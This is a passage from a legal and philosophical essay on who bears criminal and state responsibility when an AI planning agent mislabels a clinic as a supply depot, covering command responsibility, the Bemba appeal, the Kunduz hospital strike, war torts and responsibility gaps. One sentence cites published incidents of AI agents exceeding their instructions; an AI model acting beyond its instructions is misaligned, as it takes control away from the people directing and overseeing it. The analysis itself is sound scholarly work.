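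On appeal, the judges confirmed that courts must look at the real exercise of power, not at titles. The IRMCT, the tribunal's successor body, quotes the ruling in *Superior responsibility*. A court may presume that a superior with formal authority had effective control, but the defence can rebut this. Judges also look at practical signs of control. The Case Matrix Network quotes a list from one judgment that includes the power to issue orders, whether people obeyed them, what staff and equipment the accused had, and whether he could enforce discipline.

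#### A crime by subordinates

A superior is responsible under Article 28 only if someone under their control committed a crime. The article (*Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*, reproduced by Public.Law) covers only "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court", which in a case like the river crossing normally means a war crime. A terrible accident does not count, however badly the commander supervised the people involved.

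#### Knowledge, or a duty to know

The texts differ most on what the superior must have known.

| Text | Which superiors | What they must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | All | They knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was happening or about to happen |
| Statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal | All | They knew or had reason to know |
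| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders, and people effectively acting as such | They knew or, in the circumstances, should have known |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, such as civilian officials | They knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |

Under the "had reason to know" standard, a superior's information need not describe particular crimes, according to a passage from a Rwanda tribunal case reproduced by the Case Matrix Network. The information only has to be alarming enough to put the superior on notice that subordinates might commit similar crimes, and to justify further inquiry.

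"Should have known" goes further, because it can cover a commander who received no warning but would have had one if she had run her headquarters properly. According to an ICC document, even the earliest drafts of Article 28 used the phrase, although the conference that negotiated Additional Protocol I had specifically abandoned it. Critics object that it allows a court to convict a commander of a grave crime for mere negligence.

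Whether a superior is military or civilian can decide a case. Suppose that soldiers are beating prisoners and headquarters receives two vague complaints. A military commander who does not follow them up may be liable, because a careful commander would have asked questions and learned the truth. A civilian minister who received the same complaints probably would not be liable, since they did not clearly indicate a crime. For a civilian to be liable, the crimes must also concern activities within the civilian's effective responsibility and control. According to the Case Matrix Network, the Čelebići trial judges held that command responsibility covers civilian superiors only if they have a degree of control similar to a military commander's.

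#### Failure to prevent, punish or report

Finally, the superior must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution. These duties apply at different times. According to rulings collected by the Case Matrix Network, a commander who knows that her troops are about to commit a crime cannot make up for failing to act by punishing them afterward.

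According to the same collection, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal did not have to show that the superior's failure to prevent the crime had caused it. Article 28 applies to crimes that happen "as a result of" a failure to exercise proper control, so defence lawyers at the ICC can also contest causation.

### Bemba and "necessary and reasonable measures"

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese armed movement that sent troops into the Central African Republic in October 2002 to support its president. Over the next four and a half months, some of those soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged. In 2016 the ICC's trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba of these crimes as the soldiers' commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

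Bemba set up an inquiry in the first days of the operation, gave a speech to his troops, and later sent two more missions to look into the allegations. A court martial tried a lieutenant and several other soldiers. He also wrote to the UN's representative in the country and to a human rights federation that had reported on the crimes. The trial judges thought these measures grossly inadequate. The first inquiry did not pursue reports of rape or question suspects about murder, and it led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for pillaging minor items and small sums of money. The judges also found that Bemba mainly wanted to protect the movement's image.

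In June 2018 the ICC (2018) reversed the conviction on appeal, by three votes to two. The majority interpreted the duty to take measures as follows:

- A commander need not take every conceivable measure, and a court cannot blame her for failing to do something she had no power to do.
- She may weigh costs and benefits, including the effect on operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that she can reasonably expect to work.
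- The trial judges must identify specific measures that a reasonably diligent commander in her position would have taken. A list of things she might have done, drawn up with hindsight, is not enough.
- When an independent inquiry falls short, the court should ask whether the flaws were serious, whether the commander knew of them, whether it was possible to correct them, and whether she had the authority to do so.

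Applying this, the majority found seven serious errors in the trial judgment. For example, the trial judges paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating from a distance in a foreign country, and ignored Bemba's claim that he wrote to the Central African prime minister asking for an international inquiry. They also treated his concern for the movement's reputation as a sign that his measures were not genuine, although a commander can act properly while also wanting to protect the force's image.

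The majority also thought the scale of the crimes mattered. It held that many of the acts in the conviction fell outside the charges, leaving one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It reasoned that measures too weak against 500 crimes might be sufficient against 20.

Judges Monageng and Hofmański would have upheld Bemba's conviction. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), they thought the majority had abandoned the usual practice of giving some deference to trial judges on the facts. They noted that Bemba could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. They also said the majority was wrong to focus on whether the defects in each inquiry were his fault. In their view, the question was whether he had done everything necessary and reasonable, taking into account what he did do.

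The dissenting judges also objected that the majority had raised doubts about the extent of the crimes, Bemba's knowledge and his control over the troops without resolving any of them. A commentary published by International Justice Monitor (2018) reported harsh criticism of the acquittal.

The majority's demand for specific measures seems fair, since no commander can defend herself against a general claim that she should have supervised better. But the dissenters make a good point about the unresolved doubts, because it is hard to say whether a commander's response was adequate without deciding what she was responding to.

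A prosecutor in a case involving AI would face the same demand for specifics. The prosecutor would have to name a step the commander should have taken, such as ordering a separate check of medical buildings, and show that it was available to her at the time. Saying that she should have "overseen the system" would not be enough.

### Whether an AI agent can be the subordinate

A commander can give a planning agent orders, cut off its resources or have it shut down. If command responsibility depended only on control, many agents would qualify as subordinates.

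However, command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. The ICC can try only natural persons, and most of the crimes in its statute require intent and knowledge. Criminal law does not treat an AI agent as capable of either, even if the agent has a goal and its memory contains a note about the clinic. An agent that mislabels the clinic therefore commits no crime, and there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be responsible.

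Nobody can punish an AI agent, which is also hard to reconcile with a commander's duty to refer crimes for prosecution. This part of the argument is weaker than the point that the agent cannot commit the crime, because a commander may be liable for the crimes of a soldier who died the next day, and Article 28 does not require the soldier's conviction.

The Nuremberg tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities", which the ICTY appeal judges quoted in their Čelebići judgment, gives this conclusion less support than it may seem to. The Nuremberg judges were talking about states. They were rejecting the idea that individuals could avoid responsibility by attributing their acts to a government, and had no reason to consider whether a machine could commit a crime.

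Leaving the agent out of the analysis does not always help, because the people around it may not have committed a crime either. In the original river-crossing example, the two officers check the list too quickly and believe the building is a depot. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally attack a hospital or a civilian building, and the officers do not intend to attack either. They may have been negligent, but negligence alone would not make them guilty of this crime.

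The words "should have known" in Article 28 lower the standard only for the commander, who can be liable even if she didn't know about her subordinates' crimes. If everyone below her made an honest mistake, there is no crime that she should have known about. Whether her own approval of the strike makes her liable is a separate question, which depends on her state of mind.

### The people who configure and use the agent

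A planning agent does not replace every subordinate. Officers still write the requests, decide which databases to connect, and check the results. If one of them uses the agent to commit a crime, the commander can be responsible just as she could if the officer had used a rifle.

If an officer deliberately disconnects the database of medical buildings so that clinics will appear on target lists as ordinary structures, the crime is his, even though the agent works as designed. The agent's lack of a guilty mind makes no difference, because the officer has one. His superior may also be liable if she should have known what he was doing and let him continue.

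Effective control is harder to establish over people outside the armed forces. A supplier's engineer who configures the agent may work in the same building as the commander, but he takes instructions from his employer. If the commander can only complain to the company, a court may well find that she does not control him. His manager might count as a civilian superior, but only if the manager has control similar to a military commander's, and the stricter knowledge test in Article 28(b) would apply. A ministry can make control easier to establish by putting such engineers under an officer who can supervise them and remove them from the work.

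Pointing to the staff is therefore a good reply to the claim that AI makes command responsibility obsolete, but it does not cover the case that worries people most, in which an AI agent and several careless people cause a disaster that no one intended.

### Extending the doctrine by analogy

Some lawyers would treat an AI agent as if it were a commander's subordinate. The commander would be liable if the agent did something that would have been a war crime had a person done it, and if she knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures. This approach is attractive because she has chosen to use the agent, can limit it, and is much better placed than its victims to prevent harm.

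If a lieutenant honestly mistakes a clinic for a depot and attacks it, he has not intentionally attacked a clinic. To treat an AI agent's identical mistake as an intentional attack, a court would have to compare the agent to a lieutenant who knew the truth. The commander would then be liable for the agent's error, but not for the same error by a human subordinate. Perhaps she should face a stricter rule for machines, since nobody can deter them directly, but that would be a new rule, and its supporters should defend it as one.

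Judges would also struggle to adopt this rule on their own, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires them to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. A court can still clarify the law, as the ICTY judges said when they rejected a similar argument in the Čelebići appeal, but that case concerned acts such as murder and torture, which everyone already recognised as wrong. Treating a software error as a subordinate's crime would be a much larger step, and the rule should be in a statute before commanders face prosecution under it.

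Another possibility is to make a commander's failure to supervise an agent an offence in itself. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander ignored a serious and known danger, for instance by keeping an agent in use after it had repeatedly put protected buildings on target lists. The court would not have to treat the agent as guilty of a crime. The High Command judges' idea of a personal dereliction and the disciplinary responsibility mentioned in Article 86 both lend some support to this approach. The main drawback is that the offence would probably carry a lighter sentence and less stigma than a war crime, which may seem inadequate to the people who used the clinic.

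Either reform would have to settle what a commander ought to foresee when she uses a system whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question, mainly under the civil law of negligence. It argues that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. It also argues that those who deploy agents cannot use unpredictability as an excuse, because published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions.

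This is a reasonable approach to compensation, but for a criminal offence a court should probably ask for something closer to the "sufficiently alarming" information that the Rwanda tribunal looked for. Every commander who uses an agent knows in general that agents make mistakes, but one who receives a report that their agent used an outdated building list last week has a specific reason to act.

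Blycha and colleagues also say it is an open question whether the law should impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on whoever deploys an agent. That could work for compensation, because the ministry can pay. It would be a poor basis for convicting a commander, and the majority in Bemba expressly said that Article 28 is not a form of strict liability. A commander may be unable to correct a fault in the model, but she can stop using the agent or add a human check, and a fair rule would judge her on measures like these.

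### A guilty officer at the river crossing

In this variant of the river-crossing example, the agent again lists the clinic as a supply depot. One of the two staff officers who check the list knows that the building is a working clinic but leaves it on the list because he wants the force to destroy it. The commander has already received two reports that this officer knowingly left protected buildings on earlier lists. She ignored both reports, and the officer is still checking targets when the crossing begins.

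The commander has effective control over the officer if she can give him orders, discipline him and take him off the work. The officer may also have committed a crime, because he knew the building was a clinic and that the force would strike everything on the list. A court could treat him as a participant in an intentional attack on a clinic, even though the people who fired believed they were hitting a depot. His lawyer might argue that he thought enemy fighters were using the building, so the prosecutor would need evidence of what he believed. The agent's log probably wouldn't provide it, since it would record only that the agent generated the label and that he didn't change it.

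The two reports probably satisfy the knowledge test for a military commander. They warned her about the same kind of crime by the same man, although they did not mention this clinic. If they had said only that his work was careless, the case against her would be much weaker. A civilian official in her place might also have a better defence, particularly if the reports were vague, because the prosecutor would have to show that the official consciously disregarded a clear indication of a crime.

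The prosecutor could easily name measures that she should have taken, such as moving the officer to other duties, having someone else check all medical buildings, and referring the reports to the military police. The Bemba majority let commanders weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, but that would help her little, because replacing one officer hardly disrupts an operation. The prosecutor would also have to show that the strike resulted from her failure to control him properly. This looks possible, since a different officer with the same knowledge would have removed the clinic from the list.

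Suppose instead that she had responded to the first report by appointing an independent inquiry, which read the agent's logs, found nothing unusual and cleared him. Under the majority's approach, a court would ask whether she knew that the inquiry had looked only at the logs and whether she could have told it to interview people. She might escape liability if she reasonably thought the inquiry had done its job properly. The dissenters would be more likely to ask why she left him in charge of target lists during the inquiry.

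The case also becomes harder if an AI agent summarises incoming reports, an obvious use in the many headquarters that receive more messages than a commander can read. If the agent left the two complaints out of the commander's daily summary, she did not ignore them in the ordinary sense. Under Additional Protocol I, her lawyers could argue that she never "had" the information, although it was in her own headquarters. The "should have known" standard in the Rome Statute weakens that defence, because a careful commander would have made sure that allegations of war crimes reached her by some route that did not depend on the summary.

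## Liability for one's own approval, and the responsibility of the state

The commander at the river crossing approved the strike herself, so a prosecutor can seek to charge her without finding a guilty subordinate. The prosecutor can ask whether her decision was lawful and, if not, what she knew and intended when she made it.

### What the law requires of the person who approves

Additional Protocol I imposes three main duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution, under Article 57, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives without special protection, to choose weapons and tactics that limit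 civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if a target turns out to be protected. Because the article covers planners, both the commander and the two officers who check the target list have a duty to verify.

Courts judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time. Trabucco and Larsen trace the idea to the Nuremberg trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The pursuit never came, but the judges acquitted him on that charge because of what he had known when he gave the order.

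The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges assessed proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her".

A mistake about a building also distorts the judgement about proportionality. If the commander believes that the clinic is a supply depot, she expects few civilian casualties and a real military gain, and she may apply the rule correctly to that mistaken belief.

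### Verifying an agent's summary

The Galić test becomes harder to apply when the commander's information is an agent's summary. The note about the clinic was in a database that somebody at her headquarters could have opened, so in one sense it was available to her, but she saw only the summary. The words "reasonable use" suggest that she cannot treat the summary as the limit of what she could have known, but that she does not have to search every system herself. A court would probably ask what a careful commander with the same tool and the same few hours would have told somebody to check.

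To verify the summary, an officer needs a source that the agent did not produce or select. If the two officers compare the coordinates with the agent's own descriptions, they confirm only that the list is internally consistent. Asking the agent whether it is sure adds little, since it may answer from the same documents. Comparing the 40 targets with a separate register of medical sites would be an independent check and would probably take little time.

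How much an officer can check depends on the time available. Trabucco and Larsen distinguish deliberate targeting, in which planners select targets in advance, from dynamic targeting, in which a force responds to targets that appear at short notice. The same legal rules apply to both. The river crossing has elements of each, because there is little time to act against the enemy's boats, but the supposed depot has stood in the same place for years. An officer who cannot check all 40 targets properly could start with the buildings, and the commander could hold off on striking any that remain doubtful.

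Trabucco and Larsen worry that a commander often cannot tell how an AI system reached a recommendation, or confirm that it worked as intended. They recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the reasonable commander standard. This is sensible, but at the river crossing, a list of the databases the agent had searched would have been more useful than any explanation of the model.

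They also expect AI to create a demand for greater certainty in targeting. Better tools may change what counts as feasible. If an agent can search a dozen systems in a minute, a commander will struggle to argue that there was no time to consult one more.

A failure to take feasible precautions breaks the law of war and can lead to discipline or make the state responsible, but it is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. To convict the commander, a prosecutor has to prove that she had the required state of mind.

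### From intent to negligence

Lawyers rank the relevant states of mind roughly as follows, from the most to the least blameworthy.

| State of mind | Meaning | At the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wants to bring the result about | The commander wants to destroy the clinic |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result | She knows the building is a clinic and approves the strike anyway |
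| Recklessness | The person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without justification | She realises the building may well be a clinic and does not have anyone check |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of a risk that a careful person would have noticed | It never occurs to her that the list may be out of date, though it should have |

Many legal systems also use dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. It is close to recklessness, and the two often appear together in arguments about war crimes.

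The difference between recklessness and negligence matters most here. Both involve taking a risk that a careful commander would not take, but a reckless commander knows about the risk.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. If a crime involves a consequence, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads this as excluding both recklessness and dolus eventualis. It cites the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, in which the ICC declined to base liability on foreseeing or accepting a risk.

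The ICTY applied a lower standard of intent than the ICC does. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol takes "wilfully" to cover recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the ICTY adopted that reading in Galić. The ICTY has since closed, but other courts can still follow its interpretation. A commander who knowingly takes the risk that a building is a clinic might therefore be convicted by a court that follows Galić but acquitted at the ICC.

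The main argument for the stricter rule is that commanders knowingly put civilians at risk in many lawful attacks. If awareness of a risk were enough for a conviction, few would be safe from prosecution. The argument against it is that it protects a commander who suspects something is wrong and decides not to check. The lower standard, recklessness, seems preferable because it covers only unjustified risks, and a commander who took the feasible precautions would have a good defense.

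Lowering the standard would have limited effect in cases involving AI. Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines attacks on civilians that involve semi-autonomous weapons or AI support for targeting decisions. According to a summary in the Asser Institute's *New publication* notice, Bo found that even dolus eventualis could be insufficient in most cases where people and machines work together. One reason is that autonomy changes the conditions in which people think. A court would have to find that a commander accepted the risk, but a commander who receives a tidy list of 40 plausible targets may never become aware of it.

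Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, predicts that the law will move from direct intent towards knowledge and risk. Cases would then depend on whether the user could foresee and understand the danger to protected people and buildings. When she wrote, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

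A known error rate would make any such standard hard to apply. Suppose that each entry on an agent's target lists has a 1 per cent chance of being a protected building, independently of the others. The chance that a list of 40 contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. Over ten such lists, it rises to about 98 per cent. The commander can be almost certain that the agent will eventually send her forces against a protected building, although she has no reason to suspect any particular entry.

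A commander who knows the error rate of an AI-generated target list can hardly be said to know that she is attacking a clinic. Lists that people compile also have error rates, and nobody thinks that every commander who relies on a fallible intelligence section intends its mistakes. But a commander who knows the rate, and could have reduced it with a simple check, will find it hard to say that she took all feasible precautions.

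### The same approval with and without a warning

Suppose nobody has told the commander that the agent misses databases. It has passed its tests, its earlier lists were sound, and her officers report no problems. She believes the building is a depot, so she neither intends to attack a clinic nor knows that she is attacking one. She is not reckless either, because she is unaware of any serious risk. A prosecutor would probably have no case under Article 30 or the Galić standard.

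The law treats ordinary weapons similarly. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, gives the example of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it is not criminally responsible if he did not suspect it might malfunction. The commander at the river crossing could still have been negligent if, for instance, she never asked which databases the agent could search, and her superiors could discipline her for that.

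Now suppose an intelligence officer told her last week that the agent had failed to search the medical database and had listed an aid station as a warehouse. The officer caught the mistake in time. The commander changed nothing, and she approves the river-crossing plan in five minutes as before. She still believes the building is a depot.

By doing nothing after that warning, she has almost certainly failed to take feasible precautions, because she could have told someone to compare the list with the medical database. Trabucco and Larsen go further and say that a commander must stop using a system as soon as reasonable doubt about its reliability becomes apparent. That rule seems too strict for one error with a known cause and an easy remedy.

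Whether she has committed a crime depends on the court's standard. Under Galić, a prosecutor could argue that she knew of a serious risk and took it without justification. Her lawyers might reply that she thought the engineers had fixed the fault, or that she expected her officers to catch any mistake as they had the week before. If she really believed either, she was careless rather than reckless.

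She would probably still be acquitted at the ICC, because being warned that the agent sometimes mislabels medical buildings does not amount to knowing that this building is a clinic. The result would be different if an officer had told her before the approval that the "depot" was treating patients.

These rules give a commander a reason to avoid hearing about an agent's failures. Article 28 can hold a military commander responsible for subordinates' crimes that she should have known about, but Article 30 has no "should have known" standard for an attack of her own. Army rules that require staff to report failures to every commander who uses the tool would reduce the problem, because it would be harder for her to claim that nobody had told her.

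A late warning creates a different difficulty. In the version of the example where the agent sends the tasking messages, an officer might discover the clinic after the commander approves the strike but before it happens. If he tells her and she does nothing, she breaks the duty to cancel the attack, but a prosecutor would have to charge her for an omission.

*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) points out that liability for committing a crime by omission seems to be limited to crimes defined by a result. The grave breach in Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury. The Rome Statute instead punishes the act of directing an attack, whether or not anyone dies, so her silence after approving the attack may not be enough to make her liable under it. A court might avoid this problem by treating her approval and later silence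 as a single course of conduct. The limit matters because Bo expects failures of supervision to become the main human cause of civilian harm as machines take over more of the targeting.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, according to WGBH's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined In Mistaken Airstrikes On Afghan Hospital* (2016). It predates AI planning agents, but it shows what happened to the people involved when a force with an ordinary human chain of command hit a hospital by mistake.

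CENTCOM (2016), the US headquarters for the region, published a summary of the military's inquiry. Three generals from outside Afghanistan led it, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. They found that the aircrew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away. The crew and the US ground force they were supporting believed throughout that they had the right building. The generals attributed the mistake to human error, compounded by process and equipment failures. They listed fatigue and the high pace of operations as contributing factors.

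The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The inquiry did not conclude that these breaches were a war crime, a label CENTCOM said was "typically reserved for intentional acts".

The inquiry identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible disciplinary or administrative action. Mic's *US Airstrike on Afghan Doctors Without Borders Hospital Ruled Mistake*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military suspended one and removed him from his post, reprimanded seven by letter, sent six for counselling and ordered two to retrain. RFE/RL reported that none faced a court martial.

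MSF called the strike a war crime and demanded an international investigation. DW's *US military* report noted that the charity doubted the attack was a mistake. The Department of Defense rejected an independent inquiry, so the findings about what the crew knew came from the armed forces that carried out the strike.

If those findings are right, they explain why nobody was charged with intentionally attacking a hospital, but not fully why there were no criminal charges at all. Under the Galić standard, investigators would also have had to consider recklessness, and American military law punishes some deaths caused by culpable negligence. Senior officers chose reprimands and retraining rather than criminal charges, and CENTCOM did not explain that choice in detail.

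After the strike, US forces began preloading their no-strike list, a database of protected sites, into aircraft systems so that crews would depend less on messages received in flight. This suggests a failure much like the one at the river crossing. A database that could have prevented the mistake existed, but the people who chose the target were not using it.

### When the state is responsible

A claimant seeking reparation from a state has to show that the conduct belonged to the state and broke an international obligation, but does not have to show that any individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. At the river crossing, it is easy to show that the conduct belonged to the state, because a commander approved the strike and her forces carried it out. Whether the agent sent the messages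 should make little difference, since the force had put it to that use.

Showing a breach is harder. If the legal test is what attackers reasonably expected, a strike based on a reasonable mistake may break no rule, and the state then owes nothing. But the state's conduct includes the work of everyone who acts for it. One official decided which databases to connect, another set the time for checking, and a third filed the report about missed records without passing it on. Each might have acted reasonably given what they knew. A claimant could still argue that the state held the note about the clinic, had feasible ways of using it, and so broke Article 57.

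A state that commits a breach must repair the consequences as far as possible. Abraham explains in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023) that reparation can include restitution, compensation and satisfaction, such as an apology, but not punitive damages. Reparation is generally owed to the other state. Injured civilians are supposed to benefit from any payment, but they usually have no right to claim it themselves.

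In 2022, the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wrongful injuries to people, property and the environment during Uganda's military activities there. The court awarded overall sums based on a general view of the evidence, without requiring proof of every injury. One judge described the sums as "snatched from thin air". That flexibility would help a state whose records the war had destroyed, although Abraham thinks it leaves the rules too vague.

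Much also depends on whether the victims' government wants to bring a claim. After Kunduz, the US command acknowledged breaches of the law of armed conflict, but the Afghan government was fighting alongside the United States and depended on its support. The victims received condolence payments, which armed forces commonly make without accepting a legal duty to pay. CENTCOM reported payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and $5.7 million to rebuild the facility. WGBH reported that victims received $3,000. Zabihullah Niazi, a nurse who lost an eye and an arm, called his payment "insulting".

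### War torts and their critics

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes an international tort system for war, under which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. Under present law, a state owes nothing if it harms civilians by accident in a lawful attack. Crootof argues that her system would make compensation more likely and give states a reason to reduce civilian harm.

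Such a rule would greatly help the people hurt at the clinic in the river crossing case. They would have to show that the strike injured them and who carried it out, but they would not have to prove what the commander knew or reconstruct the agent's search from classified logs.

*Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) considers the open questions of how serious the harm should be to justify a claim, what standards of liability and causation should apply, and which defences and remedies to allow. Abraham notes that Crootof's earlier article does not settle whether civilians or only their governments could bring a claim. If only governments could, many victims would face the same obstacle as they do now.

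Abraham's deeper objection is that Crootof's proposal blurs the difference between harming people and wronging them. The law of war permits some incidental harm to civilians, so making lawful attacks a tort would treat the same deaths as both permitted and wrongful. Crootof points out that domestic law already makes people pay for harm from lawful activities, such as keeping a dog or putting on a fireworks display. Abraham replies that a dog's owner is liable for the bite rather than for keeping the dog. He also thinks that war is unlike any dangerous peacetime activity, because part of its purpose is to injure people without their consent. He would limit the duty to pay to breaches of the law of war, and leave the right to reparation with states.

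Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* (2009) that liability that hardly depends on fault is likely to upset the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. For example, a defender who hides troops among civilians might hope to increase the compensation the attacker must pay, as well as the political damage from attacking. The effect on the attacker's behaviour is also uncertain. According to Abraham, Crootof herself doubts that war torts would directly make states more careful.

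Abraham's objection is strong against the word "tort" but much weaker against the payment itself, because a government can compensate people without declaring that it wronged them. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, propose such a scheme, modelled on an American programme from the Second World War that compensates civilian contractors for injuries and deaths from war risks. States would pay any civilian harmed by their military operations. The families from the clinic could then receive money without waiting for anyone to decide whether the commander's approval was reasonable, but they might never learn why the building was on the list.

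## The responsibility gap and misplaced blame

Compensation does not settle who deserves blame. Some philosophers think that nobody deserves blame for harm caused by certain machines. They call this a responsibility gap, where someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a paper about machines that learn. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

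### The argument

Both papers rely on three premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could know the facts that mattered.
2. When a machine learns or chooses for itself, neither its makers nor its users have enough control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.

It follows that nobody is responsible when the machine's own choice does harm.

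Matthias bases the second premise on the idea that a manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by listing in the operating manual how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write such a list for a machine that keeps learning. He imagines a Mars rover that judges new ground by comparing it with ground it has already crossed, and then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it collected after landing.

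Sparrow imagines an aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He does not blame the programmers unless they were negligent, and if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. The commander also accepted a risk, as she would with artillery, but the more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame her for the choice. He thinks the machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy. Cogley disputes this reasoning in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, but no army is close to relying on a machine to feel remorse.

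Sparrow then adds the premise that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically has that effect. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them and too young to bear the blame themselves. Matthias does not call for a ban. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to deal with the responsibility gap through its laws and moral practice.

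The river crossing differs from both examples because the planning agent's mistake was to pass on an old label. The agent did not decide to attack a clinic, and it did not need to learn anything to make that mistake.

### When a person approves every plan

Human approval weakens the second premise. The commander can reject the plan, take the depot off the list or order another check, so the agent's choice leads to a strike only if she adopts it. Sparrow grants that requiring human approval for every use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. He expects armies to drop this requirement eventually, because battles will move too fast and enemies will attack the communications that approval depends on.

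However, the commander can control the strike through her approval and still not know what the building is. If she cannot assess the plan, the problem of foresight returns. Sparrow discusses a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on the computer's identification, and Sparrow doubts that the pilot is responsible if that identification is wrong. A commander who reads "supply depot" on an agent's list is in much the same position.

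Matthias discusses human checking in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the designers intended the program for places without one. He also thinks supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than the operator or works too fast.

Unlike a remote village without a pathologist, the headquarters had someone who could have checked the list against the medical database, but nobody had arranged it. The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger for work that the staff could not repeat in any available time, such as ranking options on the basis of tens of thousands of intercepted messages. If the commander cannot assess a plan because someone allowed her only five minutes, the person who set that limit has some of the control that the argument claims nobody has.

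### Several gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on culpability. They distinguish four gaps with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might appear at the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The commander and both officers have good excuses |
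| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | The commander can say only that the agent listed the building |
| Public accountability | An explanation to a public body that can question it | The supplier treats its search method as a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Nobody thinks it is their job to ask what the agent can read |

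Bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. AI makes the problem worse by involving more people and making the system's reasoning harder to follow.

Calling a lack of active responsibility a gap stretches the term. One of the paper's examples is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that limiting the harm from her products is not her job. She may simply be at fault for believing that. The category is still useful for the river crossing, because this gap helps cause the culpability gap. If no one has the job of checking the agent's sources, everyone will later have an excuse. Giving the job to a named officer beforehand removes at least one of those excuses.

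The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. For example, a bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept such failures from AI too, if engineers keep the risk as low as technically feasible and minimise it for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but object that nobody yet knows whether society can set standards of reasonable care for AI as it does for bridges. The comparison also works less well in war, because people at risk from a bridge usually get to use it, while the patients at the clinic gain nothing from the enemy's planning agent.

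### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

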